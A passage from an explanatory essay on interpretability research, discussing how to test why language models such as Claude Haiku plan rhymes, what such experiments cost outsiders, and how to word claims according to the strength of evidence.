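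For rhymes, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same texts and, in one of them, cut only the gradient that runs from each rhyme word back to earlier positions. They would then need to check that the altered copy improvises its rhymes, because a computation that helps with the next word may also happen to help with the rhyme. If it does, they could compare the two copies' losses on verse and how often each copy writes couplets that both rhyme and make sense.

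If the planning copy does better because some rhymes need a line that leads up to them, planning should help a great deal where few words rhyme and very little where almost any line can end in a rhyme. Researchers could train new models on each kind of verse and see whether planning develops only where rhymes are scarce. They could also test the idea about training methods by having one copy finish its own poems and rewarding good ones, while training another copy on the same poems as ordinary text. If the pressure to plan comes from having to continue from one's own mistakes, the first copy should plan more.

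Anthropic's researchers could make an easier comparison without retraining Haiku. If Haiku improvises in some poems, they could look for what those poems have in common. This would explain why Haiku plans in one poem rather than another, but not why it learned to plan at all.

### Cost and access

Most outsiders can't run the whole procedure on a large model. Maar and colleagues point out that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce even the original finding, because Haiku's weights are not public. They add that training a cross-layer transcoder for a modest-sized model takes days on an expensive processor. Hanna and Ameisen say that a lack of open transcoders for large models holds back this kind of research.

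Experiments on finished open models are affordable. The project's page on the funding site Manifund puts the computing costs for Maar and colleagues' research at roughly 600 to 800 dollars. Hanna and Ameisen estimate that their experiments would take about a day on one high-end processor, and Jacopin used a single consumer graphics card. Such experiments can establish roles and compare explanations, but they can't show what the same model would have learned under different conditions.

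Open checkpoints such as Pythia's help with part of the problem, but they cover only training runs that have already been done, which may not include one where the rival mechanism prevailed. Rhymes are harder still to study this way, because the models that outsiders can afford to retrain also show the weakest signs of planning.

Small models could stand in for large ones if both use the same mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* suggests this for Pythia, where the 160-million-parameter model had high congruity with the 2.8-billion-parameter model on the sentences about Mary and John. Studying the small model would save a lot of work in finding out what the components do, but it is a riskier way to explain why the large model has them. A small model might learn a mechanism because it lacks the capacity for a better one, while a large model might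 learn the same mechanism because it was the quickest to learn.

For now, only the developers of large models can run many of these comparisons. They could help others by releasing checkpoints from several seeds and publishing the runs in which a different mechanism formed.

### Wording

Researchers who can't complete the procedure can still say how far they got. *Design Principles*, an online framework for judging interpretability claims, recommends describing most circuits found in one model on one task as "causally suggestive" or "mechanistically supported". It reserves "triangulated" for claims with evidence from several tasks or scales, and "validated" for those that pass a full audit of five kinds of validity. It also warns against presenting a result about particular components as if it established the model's algorithm.

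These grades suit role claims. Claims about why a network uses a component need wording of their own, which the lower rows of this table suggest:

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| A probe decodes the surname better than it does from random networks | "The activations here contain information about the surname" |
| Ablation changes the answer | "This head affects the answer in this network, on these prompts" |
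| Specific patches have the predicted effects | "This head copies the surname" |
| Several methods find no such head | "These methods did not recover an induction head" |
| Networks trained without the head do equally well | "Networks of this design can do the task without this head" |
| Position look-up has a higher loss in a fair comparison | "Tagging does better than look-up on texts of this length" |
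| The ranking reverses as predicted, and new networks follow it | "Networks learn tagging rather than look-up because the texts are long" |

Jacopin's handling of a negative result is a good example of such care. An earlier version of the paper reported that the small models improvise. After reviewers objected, Jacopin wrote that the planning site was "not recovered" and left open the possibility that the models plan in some way the experiments couldn't detect.

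The claim about Haiku can be called "mechanistically supported" for the carrot couplet. There, Haiku used features for "rabbit" at the newline to choose both the last word and some of the words before it. The broader claim "Claude plans its rhymes" should include at least an "often", because the features appeared in only half of the poems. "Claude plans because planning produces better poems" may well be true, but there is not yet a version of Claude that writes without planning to compare it with.
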